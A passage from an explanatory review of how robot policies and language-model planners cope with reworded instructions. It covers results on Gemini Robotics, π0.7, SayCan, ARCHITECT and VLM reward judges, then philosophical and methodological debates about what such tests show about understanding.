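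*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports the same kinds of test on the two-armed robot, a pair of Franka arms and a humanoid. The new model followed reworded instructions better than its predecessors on all three. Again, the tests compare products, and the developers warn that one of the older models had less training data.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) also tested eight versions of a smaller model, Gemini Robotics On-Device. Its more than 1,600 physical trials included 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions were rephrased, contained typing errors, were written in Spanish or gave more or less detail. People judged each attempt a success or a failure. The trials were meant to check whether a video-generating model could predict how the eight versions would rank, and the model did so. The analysis pools all the wordings, so it doesn't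 estimate how rewording affected the success rate.

The same study found a failure much like those on LIBERO. When the developers added an unfamiliar object to a scene and named it in the instruction, the robot often went for a familiar object instead. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it approached a banana. The developers saw this behavior in the generated videos, but physical trials confirmed that new objects hurt performance more than new backgrounds or distracting toys did. Strong models can also have trouble matching an unfamiliar name to the right object.

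All of these results describe models from 2025. Google DeepMind has since released two more generations. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced the first in July, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the second in November.

### π0.7 in unfamiliar kitchens

Physical Intelligence has tested its own models on longer and less predictable requests. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested the roughly 5-billion-parameter model of that name in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from its training data. Each of the 14 scenarios was a sequence of three to six instructions. π0.7 followed a much larger share of the instructions than π0.5 or its successor, π0.6.

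A second experiment compared familiar phrasing with deliberately unusual phrasing. π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 all managed plain commands such as "pick up the spoon". The older two did much worse when asked to "pick up the object I would use to eat soup", or to get the fruit from whichever plate was biggest. Only some of these requests are strict paraphrases. The first describes a spoon by its use, but the second requires comparing the plates, which is harder regardless of wording.

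π0.7 did better still with help from a second model that draws pictures. This model receives the current camera images and the command, and generates an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later. π0.7 then acts on the picture as well as the text. The image generator learned from a vast number of captioned pictures on the web, so it has a good chance of knowing what people eat soup with. If "spoon" and the roundabout description lead to the same picture, the movement has a common target that doesn't depend on the wording.

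Ai and colleagues also ran something close to a wrong-instruction test on hardware. In the training data, the robot always cleared a table by putting trash in the trash can and dishes in a bin. They told it to do the reverse with twelve objects. They also asked it to move food from the microwave to the refrigerator, when it had only practiced moving food the other way. π0.7 followed both instructions much better than the earlier models did. It needed the generated pictures to succeed on the microwave task, so the instruction alone was apparently not enough to override its training.

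It is hard to say how new any of this phrasing was to π0.7. When a model is trained on ten LIBERO sentences, a researcher can check whether "range" ever replaced "stove". Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is too large and varied to determine which tasks are truly unseen, and that they can't easily measure how novel an instruction is. π0.7's success with ordinary variation may therefore reflect broad training data more than an ability to handle new wording, though the difference may not matter much to someone who wants a robot to clear the table.

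### A language model above the controller

Another approach divides the work. A language model interprets the request and passes short commands to a separate controller, which moves the robot. SayCan, a Google system from 2022, was an early example. Its robot had a fixed list of skills, each with a short description. A language model estimated how useful each skill k would be as the next step toward the request ℓ, a second learned model estimated how likely the skill was to succeed in the current situation o, and the robot performed the skill with the highest product:

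score(k) = p(k is useful | ℓ) · p(k succeeds | o)

The user's wording affects only the first factor, so it can make the robot choose the wrong skill but can't change how the robot moves while carrying out a skill.

Later systems dropped the fixed list and let the upper model write its commands freely. Physical Intelligence's Hi Robot (2025) and the full Gemini Robotics 1.5 system both work this way. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* gives the example of a user who says "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London".

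1. The upper model, called the orchestrator, looks up the user's itinerary and the weather forecast and decides what to pack.
2. It sends the controller a command such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage".
3. The controller, itself a VLA, breaks this into steps of a few seconds, such as "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe".
4. It carries out each step, sometimes after first writing out a movement such as "move the gripper to the left".
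5. The orchestrator checks whether the command has succeeded and decides when to send the next one.

Google DeepMind released a newer model for this higher-level role in July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes it as a large improvement in directing tools and several robots at once.

A little algebra shows what the division can achieve. Let c be the command that the upper model writes and S(c) the controller's success rate with that command. The success rate for a user's wording ℓ is then

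success(ℓ) = Σ_c p(c | o, ℓ) · S(c)

As with π0.5's subtasks, paraphrases that lead to the same command have the same success rate, S(c), which may be high or low. Suppose an upper model turned every request about the apple into "Take the apple and place it onto the pan". A robot with π0.5 as its controller would respond to all users identically, and the results above suggest it might fail them all, even though "Grab the apple and set it on the pan" might have worked.

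The controller is therefore sensitive to the upper model's wording instead of the user's. This is still progress, because developers can't choose how people talk but can choose the wording of commands sent from one model to another. Watts and Cui's rewriting rules also take advantage of this. However, anything the upper model leaves out of its command, such as a request to be gentle, never reaches the controller.

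An upper layer is useful only if the controller also responds to language. In the original π0 experiments, Black and colleagues gave policies either the overall task, such as "bag the groceries", or a series of intermediate commands, with ten attempts per task. The intermediate commands helped π0. A smaller policy without a pretrained vision-language model followed language poorly and, on the whole, did no better with intermediate commands, even when an expert supplied them.

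π0.7 shows how much the wording of those commands can matter. A Physical Intelligence researcher described an early experiment with an air fryer that succeeded 5% of the time, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. After about half an hour spent improving how the team explained the task to the model, success rose to 95%. This is an anecdote without a trial count, and the new explanation may have added information as well as changing the words. Still, the model did not change, so it had been capable of the movements all along.

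Ai and colleagues found a way to automate that kind of discovery. A person coaches π0.7 through a new task with spoken steps, such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The researchers then train an upper model on these commands so that it learns to give similar ones at the right moments. On five new tasks, the robot did roughly as well with the upper model as with the live coach. Because people gave the commands while watching the robot respond, the upper model should tend to learn phrasing that the controller can follow.

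### Programs instead of commands

ARCHITECT's language model, Claude Opus 4.6, first requests a description of the scene, then writes a program that calls separate tools. To put a banana in a frying pan, the program calls one tool to find "banana" and another to find a place for it on "frying pan". Ordinary motion-planning software computes the path, so no learned controller takes sentences as input. Synonyms, word order and misspellings in the instruction don't carry over into the program, which passes only a couple of nouns to the vision tools.

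That would explain why rewording barely affected ARCHITECT in the apple test. Its only failure on the twelve clear rewordings came about four fifths of the way through the task, so the language model had probably understood the request. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a language-model planner can handle paraphrased instructions, but it covers only one task, and the planner's developers ran it.

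A robot can interpret a request correctly and still fail to carry it out, so a layered system that is nearly unaffected by rewording can perform worse than a VLA that is sensitive to it. In the eight-task comparison, ARCHITECT averaged 81% after an expert had corrected it in up to five practice attempts per task. When a vision-language model supplied the corrections instead, ARCHITECT averaged 38%, about the same as π0.5. Three older systems that also use language models to plan or write programs, Code as Policies, Inner Monologue and ProgPrompt, averaged between 18% and 28%. ARCHITECT's failures came mainly from bad grasps, along with errors in judging depth and planning a path.

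### General models that control the robot directly

By late 2026, some general-purpose models could also act as the controller. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes trials at the data company Toloka in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a physical two-armed robot. In the harder of two tests, the robot had to put a named object into a named container, with three objects and two containers on the table. Each test had 20 fixed scenes.

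| How the robot used GPT-6 Astra | One object, one container | Three objects, two containers |
|---|---|---|
| Astra wrote conventional control software in advance | 60% | 30% |
| Astra chose from predefined movements, using text descriptions | 25% | – |
| Astra controlled the movements from what the cameras saw | – | 90% |

A robot that chose at random would pick the right combination one time in six, so 90% is strong evidence that Astra used the instruction. Astra was not fine-tuned on robot demonstrations for the task, so it had no training instructions whose wording it could have memorized. That removes the most likely cause of the brittleness in VLAs trained on LIBERO. However, these two tests measured whether the robot chose what the instruction named, not whether rewording the instruction changed the result.

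The interface between language and movement seems to have mattered a great deal. The same model did far worse on the easier test, where it used text descriptions and a menu of movements, than on the harder test, where it had direct control. The conventional software usually identified the right object but failed on awkward shapes, such as clamps, that nobody had planned for. Direct control was slow and cost about $5 per attempt, so it is probably impractical for now for everyday tasks such as clearing a table.

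### Models that judge the robot

A third use of language models in robotics is to score a robot's attempts at a task. A robot that learns by reinforcement learning needs a reward for doing the task. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) explain in *RoboReward* that in the physical world this reward usually comes from either people labeling attempts by hand or rules that break easily. Many researchers therefore give a vision-language model the instruction and a recording of the attempt, and ask it how much of the task the robot completed.

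The judge's answer can depend on the wording too. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, collected 2,390 recordings of physical robots with known levels of progress, and 21,673 checked paraphrases of their instructions, or about nine per recording. For a recording τ and two equivalent instructions, a sound judge r should satisfy

r(τ, ℓ₁) = r(τ, ℓ₂)

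because nothing about the robot's behavior has changed. Both commercial and open models often violated this. Rewording the instruction could move the same recording from failure to success or back. The scores became less stable as the paraphrases moved further from the original, and neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably helped. Models trained specifically to judge robot recordings were much steadier.

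In training, an unstable judge would reward the same movement under one wording of an instruction but not under another. That could teach a policy the sensitivity to wording that its developers want to remove.

It could also distort the tests. Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of attempts whatever the wording, and the judge wrongly passes 5% of failures. If the judge recognizes 95% of successes with the original instruction, the measured success rate is

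0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 77%

If the judge model recognizes only 85% of the robot's successes when it receives a paraphrase, the measured success rate falls to 69%. The robot would appear to perform 8 points worse on paraphrases even though its behavior had not changed. This error cannot affect LIBERO's scores, because its success test never uses the instruction. Researchers who use a model as the judge can avoid much of the error by giving it one fixed description of the goal, whatever wording the robot received.

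## What passing or failing shows about understanding

If a robot succeeds with 95 of 100 rewordings of its instructions, concluding that it understands them requires assuming that it succeeded because of the words, that it would do about as well with untried wordings, and that this behavior amounts to understanding. Experiments can check whether the words mattered, and statistics can help estimate how well the robot would do with other wordings. Whether its behavior amounts to understanding depends on what understanding is, which philosophers disagree about. Failure is no easier to interpret, because a robot can fail for reasons unrelated to meaning.

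### Four imagined policies

Suppose a robot is at a table with a book, a box and a tray, all flat enough to stack. "Put the X on the Y" can then describe six tasks. The robot has been trained on only three: the book on the box, the box on the tray, and the tray on the book. The other three use the same nouns with their roles swapped, as in "put the box on the book".

Four policies could come out of this training:

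- One ignores words. It does the task it learned in the scene in front of it, and if all three tasks share a scene, it always puts the book on the box.
- One looks up sentences. It has a table of the three training instructions and does nothing when a sentence isn't in the table.
- One matches keywords. It does whichever training task has the nouns that appear in the sentence, in any order.
- One composes meanings. It connects each word to a thing or a relation, and uses the grammar to work out what goes on what.

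The table gives each policy's successes out of three.

| Test | Ignores words | Looks up sentences | Matches keywords | Composes meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training instructions, one shared scene | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rewordings that keep the nouns, a separate scene per task | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Rewordings that keep the nouns, one shared scene | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Rewordings with new nouns, one shared scene | 1 | 0 | Depends on its vocabulary | Depends on its vocabulary |
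| Another task's instruction, original task scored, one shared scene | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New combinations of known words, one shared scene | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The wrong-instruction test identifies only the policy that ignores words. That policy's language share is (1 − 1) / 1 = 0, while the share for each of the others is (3 − 0) / 3 = 100%. OpenVLA-OFT's share of 100% on LIBERO-Goal therefore fits both a policy that composes meanings and one with a table of ten sentences.

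A policy that has only memorized which action goes with which instruction will tend to fail when the instruction is reworded. But new nouns mostly test vocabulary. If nothing in training connects "carton" with the box, even a policy that works out an instruction's meaning from its words can fail. In LIBERO-Para, renamed objects caused most of the drop in performance. Kim and colleagues concluded that the policies match keywords, but a policy that understands grammar perfectly and knows few words could show the same drop.

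A test can distinguish keyword matching from composition only if it uses well-chosen new combinations of words. Every new instruction in this test has the same nouns as a training instruction but in a different order, so a policy that ignores their order always does the wrong task.

The boundary between these two policies is also gradual. If the keyword policy had one more rule, that the noun after "on" is the destination, it would pass all the new combinations in the table. It would still fail on "the box should have the book on it". Another rule would handle that sentence, but after enough rules "keyword matching" is no longer a useful description of the policy.

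Real policies don't fit neatly into one column. On *RoboFollow*, π0.5 did too badly on new combinations of known words to be combining them reliably, but much better than it did with no text. The column can also change with the scene, since OpenVLA-OFT follows the instruction in the Goal scene but ignores it in the Object scenes.

### Why passing cannot rule out a lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a lookup table to argue against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He imagined programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies make sense. A machine searches the list for conversations that begin with what a judge has typed so far, picks one and types its next line. It would converse sensibly for an hour on any subject, but Block concluded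 that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

The argument also applies to robots. If a robot's sensors have limited resolution, it can receive only a finite number of input sequences in a given time, so programmers could in principle store a sensible movement for each.

A policy trained by imitation can closely resemble Block's machine. If it responds to a stored sentence by replaying what an operator once did, the skill is the operator's. But Block thinks a machine designed by people would have its own intelligence if it had general ways of learning and solving problems.

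The list Block's machine needs would be impossibly long. He considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, so an hour-long conversation of 100 such sentences would have (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possibilities, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies to this objection that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a claim about what intelligence is.

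For a test of an actual robot, however, size matters a great deal. LIBERO-Para's 4,092 instructions, at about 60 characters each, take up a quarter of a megabyte, so a lookup table could easily hold the entire test. In general, a perfect score on any finite set of sentences can't rule out a table that gives the right response to each of them and nonsense to everything else.

If a policy follows reworded instructions that were not in its training data, it is not just looking up exact sentences, but it could still be looking up the most similar training instruction. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, a simple comparison of spellings matched nearly all paraphrases to the right training instruction. A program that only did this could therefore pass most of such a test if it performed the movements reliably.

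Testing a robot's policy on a random sample of users' requests would support a prediction about their other requests. If the policy fails on a fraction p of requests, the probability that it succeeds on n independent requests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 0.05 when p ≈ 3/n, so 300 successes out of 300 would suggest a failure rate below about 1%. The prediction holds only if the policy is fixed before the requests are sampled and the requests come from the people and situations it is meant to cover. Even then, the result would predict the robot's behavior without showing that it understands the requests, because a large enough lookup table of requests and actions could have the same failure rate.

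It is reasonable to argue that a robot which handles millions of different requests can't be looking them all up, but this argument relies on an assumption about how the robot works inside. Block makes this point against people who want to define intelligence as sensible behavior achieved without an explosion of search. By adding that condition, they accept his view that behavior alone isn't enough for intelligence.

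### Invariance tests and contrast sets

Researchers who study text models met many of these problems before roboticists did. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing specific abilities of language models. An *invariance test* makes a change to the input that should not affect the answer, such as adding a typo. A *directional test* makes a change that should shift the answer in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a message about an airline should not make a model rate the message as more positive. For a robot, rewording an instruction is an invariance test, while swapping in an instruction for a different task and scoring the robot on that task is a directional test.

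Ribeiro and colleagues' results show why a model needs to be tested both on rewordings that keep the meaning and on ones that change it. BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, had learned to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, with about 91% accuracy. Replacing words with synonyms changed their answers in only about 13% of cases. But BERT wrongly treated pairs such as "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" as equivalent 97.4% of the time, and RoBERTa did so 100% of the time. RoBERTa also judged 98.6% of the active and passive pairs that were equivalent to be different. Guessing would have been wrong on about half of each kind, so RoBERTa was evidently applying some rule that gave the wrong answer for both. Both models are small by current standards, but robot policies could easily show the same pattern, responding consistently to synonyms without understanding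 who does what to whom.

A *contrast set* is a more local version of this idea. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make small edits to test examples that usually change the correct answer. A model is *consistent* on a set if it gets every member right:

consistency(C) = 1 if ŷ = y for every (x, y) in C, and 0 otherwise

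where x is an input, y its correct answer and ŷ the model's answer. Across ten datasets, models did worse on the edited examples than on the original tests, by up to 25% in some cases.

Consistency can be measured for the imagined robot by pairing each training instruction with its reversal, such as "put the book on the box" with "put the box on the book". The keyword policy gets three of the six instructions right, a success rate of 50%, but its consistency is 0 because it gets exactly one right in every pair. A policy that chose between the two orders at random would also average 50%, but it would get both right in about a quarter of the pairs.

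Gardner and colleagues edit pictures as well as sentences. For a robot, this could mean keeping the instruction and moving the objects, so that the same words call for a different movement. Gardner and colleagues also advise against choosing edits based on where a particular model fails, since that tests the model's quirks. The one-word pairs that Watts and Cui found by searching π0's and π0.5's results have this limitation, although those pairs keep the meaning the same rather than changing it.

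Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". Failing one shows that a model draws a distinction in the wrong place, but passing doesn't confirm that the model draws it correctly for every similar input, since nobody can label every possible edit. They point out that the same is true of ordinary test sets.

### Asking for systematic ability

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, made a stronger demand, which they call *systematicity*. It means that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. They observed that any English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorized a phrase book would lack systematicity, because a person can learn any one phrase without learning the rest.

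Fodor and Pylyshyn explain systematicity by proposing that thoughts, like sentences, have parts. If "John", "loves" and "the girl" are separate parts that contribute nearly the same meaning wherever they occur, anyone who can combine them into "John loves the girl" can also combine them into "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind can't be a connectionist network, a forerunner of today's neural networks, except perhaps as the machinery that runs a system of structured symbols. That conclusion remains controversial, but one can reject it and still accept systematicity as a test.

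They also say that systematicity is a property of grammar, not vocabulary. Learning words is like learning a phrase book, since someone can know "cat" without knowing what a "deciduous conifer" is. A policy that composes meanings therefore still needs a table of words. With 20 objects and 20 destinations, that table needs 40 entries, while a table of sentences needs 20 × 20 = 400.

Lake and Baroni (2017) tested the idea in *Generalization without Systematicity*. Their dataset, SCAN, pairs each of 20,910 commands, built from 13 words, with the correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump left" means turn left and jump. They trained recurrent networks, which process a command one word at a time, on different selections of commands.

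| What the test commands required | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Longer action sequences than in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", practiced only on its own | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", practiced only on its own | 1.2% |

The randomly selected test commands were new only as combinations, because their pieces had occurred many times in training. "Jump" was harder than "turn left" because the left-turn action also occurred in training as part of many other commands, such as "walk left", while the jump action occurred only with the word "jump" by itself. Adding 8 combinations with "jump" to the training data raised accuracy to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%.

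This gradual improvement doesn't look like the discovery of a rule, and neither do some of the errors. One network got "jump right and turn left twice" right but "jump right and turn left" wrong, whereas a person who understood the longer command would normally understand the shorter one too.

Other researchers questioned how much SCAN results show. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that the dataset doesn't necessarily test for strong generalization. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports much better results from a network that handles word order and word meaning separately, so the failure wasn't a limit on neural networks in general. But a network can score better without learning a rule. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up in which convolutional networks outperformed recurrent ones but made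 unsystematic errors.

SCAN also has no scene, so a network can turn "jump" into the symbol JUMP without connecting either to anything, whereas a robot has to find the objects its instructions name. *RoboFollow* adds this requirement, and π0.5's drop in performance there on new combinations is the closest result in the robot literature to Lake and Baroni's. How a policy was trained also affects how to interpret its results on withheld paraphrases. When retrained OpenVLA succeeded on phrasings it had not seen, it may have been recombining familiar pieces, as the networks did when SCAN's test commands were chosen at random. That ability is useful in practice, but it is weaker than the ability to carry out a new combination of known words.

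### When failure hides an ability

Linguists and psychologists distinguish *competence*, the knowledge a system has, from *performance*, what it does when tested. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who compare humans with machines often neglect this distinction. Babies drop their toys because their hands are clumsy, which can make them seem not to know that things fall. But when psychologists show them an object floating without support, they look at it for longer, apparently because they expected it to fall.

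A failure can also reflect a real lack of ability. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language instead. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Because signing removed the obvious physical obstacle, this was better evidence of a missing ability than a failure to speak would have been.

An obvious reason a robot might fail is poor movement. A policy that reaches for the right bowl and drops it fails the success test, but probably not because it misunderstood the instruction. *RoboFollow*'s intent score allows for this, much as the experiment with babies did, and π0.5's intent score still fell sharply on new combinations.

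Firestone also suggests putting people under a machine's constraints. Some image classifiers label certain patterns of visual noise as a "crossword puzzle", which is less absurd given that they can only choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from such labels tended to pick the same ones as the machines. A robot that has learned ten tasks is similarly limited. It can't ask what a user means, and it usually has to move somehow. When researchers ask people what an odd request means, a fair comparison would have them choose from the same ten tasks. If people chose correctly and the robot didn't, its limited set of responses couldn't explain the failure.

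A policy can also leave an ability unused because its training didn't require it. Firestone describes image classifiers that relied on an object's texture rather than its shape until researchers trained them on pictures where texture didn't help. OpenVLA-OFT may ignore the instruction on LIBERO-Object for the same reason. But retraining is weaker evidence of what a policy could do before, because a little training on paraphrases that removes a drop in performance may have either uncovered an existing ability or created a new one.

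### What went wrong with "hot plate"?

In Watts and Cui's tests, π0.5 succeeded every time when told to "switch on the stove" but 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". There are at least three possible explanations, and further tests could distinguish them. The policy may not connect "hot plate" with the stove. The phrase may not clearly refer to the stove in that scene, especially if there is also a plate on the table. Or the policy may represent the right task but fail to turn it into movement.

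| Check | No connection to the stove | Unclear reference | Fault between meaning and movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People see the scene and touch "the hot plate" | They touch the stove | They disagree | They touch the stove |
| The robot gets "put the bowl on the hot plate" | It fails | It fails when a plate is in view | It may succeed |
| Researchers subtract features that reflect only wording | It still fails | It still fails | It succeeds |

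Yin and Zhang ran a version of the last check when they removed wording directions from VLA-Adapter. But their paraphrases mostly kept the objects' names, so the result doesn't settle what happens when an object is renamed with a phrase like "hot plate".

If π0.5 failed only because it didn't know the phrase, that is a gap in vocabulary, which any competent speaker can have. An American who has never heard a stovetop called a "hob" still understands English, and would probably manage "switch on the hob" in a kitchen where only the stove has a switch. π0.5 could carry out "switch on" when "stove" followed it. If the stove was the only thing in the scene that the robot could switch on, π0.5 lacked more than a noun, because it also didn't use the rest of the sentence to work out what the noun meant.

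### Misleading results from missing input

A *partial-input baseline* is a new model trained on only part of each example, such as a question without its picture. If it scores well, the dataset contains a shortcut. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) warn in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that a low score doesn't rule out shortcuts.

They demonstrated this with a dataset of sentence pairs, where a model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They added one code word to each sentence, and the combination indicated the answer. For example, A with B meant "implies", A with F meant "contradicts" and A with D meant "neither". Neither code word indicates the answer by itself, so a model that receives one sentence can only guess. A model that receives both can get a perfect score from the code words while ignoring what the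 sentences mean.

Real data can have shortcuts of this kind too. In the original dataset, a model given only the second sentence reached 70.1% accuracy, and adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%. A person would learn almost nothing useful from that noun alone, but it reduced the model's errors by about 15%, from 29.9% to 25.4% of examples.

LIBERO-Goal allows an even simpler shortcut. A policy needs the sentence to choose a task, but it could treat the ten sentences as arbitrary labels. With several scenes, a policy could memorize one movement for each combination of picture and sentence. It would fail if either were removed, but so would a policy that connects the words to the objects. Moving the objects would distinguish the two, and π0 failed that test on *RoboFollow*'s spatial tasks.

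A successful baseline can also mislead. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that such a baseline shows that a cue exists, but not that other models use it. On LIBERO-Object, for example, the picture is enough to identify the task, yet base OpenVLA almost always fails when the instruction is wrong.

To find out which parts of its input an existing model uses, researchers have to change that input. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes this approach for text models. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* calls its wrong-instruction test a partial-input baseline, but the test is closer to a counterfactual test because it gives an existing policy a different sentence rather than training a new policy.

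### Three views of understanding

One view is that understanding is a pattern of behavior. Block quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who held that a robot that behaves in the ways essential to a speaker has as good a claim as a person to know the language, whatever its mechanism. On this view, results on paraphrases, contrast sets and new combinations are direct evidence of whether a robot understands, and more varied tests give better evidence. The policy's inner workings matter only because they help predict what the robot would do in other situations. The main objection is Block's machine, which would behave correctly for the wrong reasons.

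Another view is that understanding words requires connecting them to the world. Harnad (1990), in *The symbol grounding problem*, compares a system that only manipulates symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more unknown symbols. In his proposed solution, as *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains it, the system first has to tell sensory inputs apart and sort them into categories. The names of those categories become its basic symbols, and it can build the rest of the language by combining them.

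*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* summarizes a related argument about language models from Bender and Koller (2020), who held that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning. The argument doesn't strictly apply to VLAs, because they also train on images and movements, but this training doesn't guarantee that they connect words to the right things. A policy might link "the bowl" to a fixed spot on the table instead of to the bowl itself. Good evidence of grounding would be that the robot finds the bowl when someone moves it or replaces it with a different-looking one, and leaves it alone when the instruction names the cup.

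Not every word needs its own connection to the senses. *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue between Harnad and GPT-4, distinguishes direct grounding through the senses from indirect grounding through other words. A robot might learn "stove" from demonstrations and reach "burner" through the similarity between the two words in text. Success with "burner" would then be evidence of indirect grounding. People born blind also learn a good deal about what animals look like from language, though they learn color least well. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) goes further and argues that language models can meet the conditions for referring to things without having a body.

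The remaining view, held by Block and by Fodor and Pylyshyn, is that understanding requires the right inner organization. Block rules out only empty kinds of processing, such as searching a list, and allows that Martians with quite different minds could be intelligent. He admits that he can't say exactly how rich the processing must be for intelligence, so his argument can disqualify a mechanism but gives no test that a robot could pass. Fodor and Pylyshyn require something more specific, an internal representation with parts that the system can recombine.

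To test that requirement, researchers could replace only the part of a policy's features that represents "bowl" with the part for "cup", and see whether the robot makes the same movement with the cup. Grant and colleagues changed π0.5's task by adding a single direction to its features, but that direction stood for a whole instruction, and a code for a whole instruction could work just as well in a lookup table.

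These views differ on whether a robot would understand instructions if it behaved flawlessly by looking up its responses in a gigantic table. They differ much less on the policies that researchers have tested on LIBERO and *RoboFollow*. A policy that can follow "put the bowl on the plate" but fails when someone moves the bowl or recombines familiar words has the wrong pattern of behavior, probably doesn't connect words to objects reliably, and shows no sign of having parts that it can freely recombine.

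### Do paraphrases mean the same thing?

Paraphrase tests seem to require that two sentences can have exactly the same meaning. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that attempts to define sameness of meaning are circular. Phrases that apply to the same things can still differ in meaning, as "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" do.

Robot tests mostly avoid having to decide whether two instructions mean the same thing, because they require only that the instructions have the same goal in the same scene. "Pick up the bowl" and "pick up the thing next to the plate" meet that requirement when the bowl is next to the plate. If someone moves the bowl away, the two instructions no longer have the same goal. A robot that still treats them alike has learned only that the two phrases happened to refer to the same object, so a good test would include scenes where they refer to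 different ones.

People also disagree about what ordinary words mean. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites research that found 5 to 13 measurably different meanings for common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed that others shared their meaning. Some disagreement about whether "dish" can mean a bowl is therefore normal, and it may help explain why human checkers judged paraphrase sets so differently.

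Indirect requests raise a different problem. "The stove is still off" is literally a report, and to recognize it as a request, a listener has to work out why the speaker said it. A speaker holding a pan of cold soup probably wants the stove turned on, while one about to clean the stove probably wants it left off. The sentence means the same in both cases, but the right response depends on the speaker's purpose, which a policy given only one image of a tabletop may have no way to infer. A policy that handles the literal meaning well could therefore fail on such a sentence because it can't make the social inference or because it lacks the information to do so.

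Success can be as hard to interpret as failure. A robot that only matches keywords may turn the stove on when it hears "the stove is still off," and so appear to have inferred what the speaker wants. A tester can check by saying "the stove is still on" when the stove is already hot. If the robot reaches for the knob to turn it on again, it was probably responding only to the word "stove" both times.
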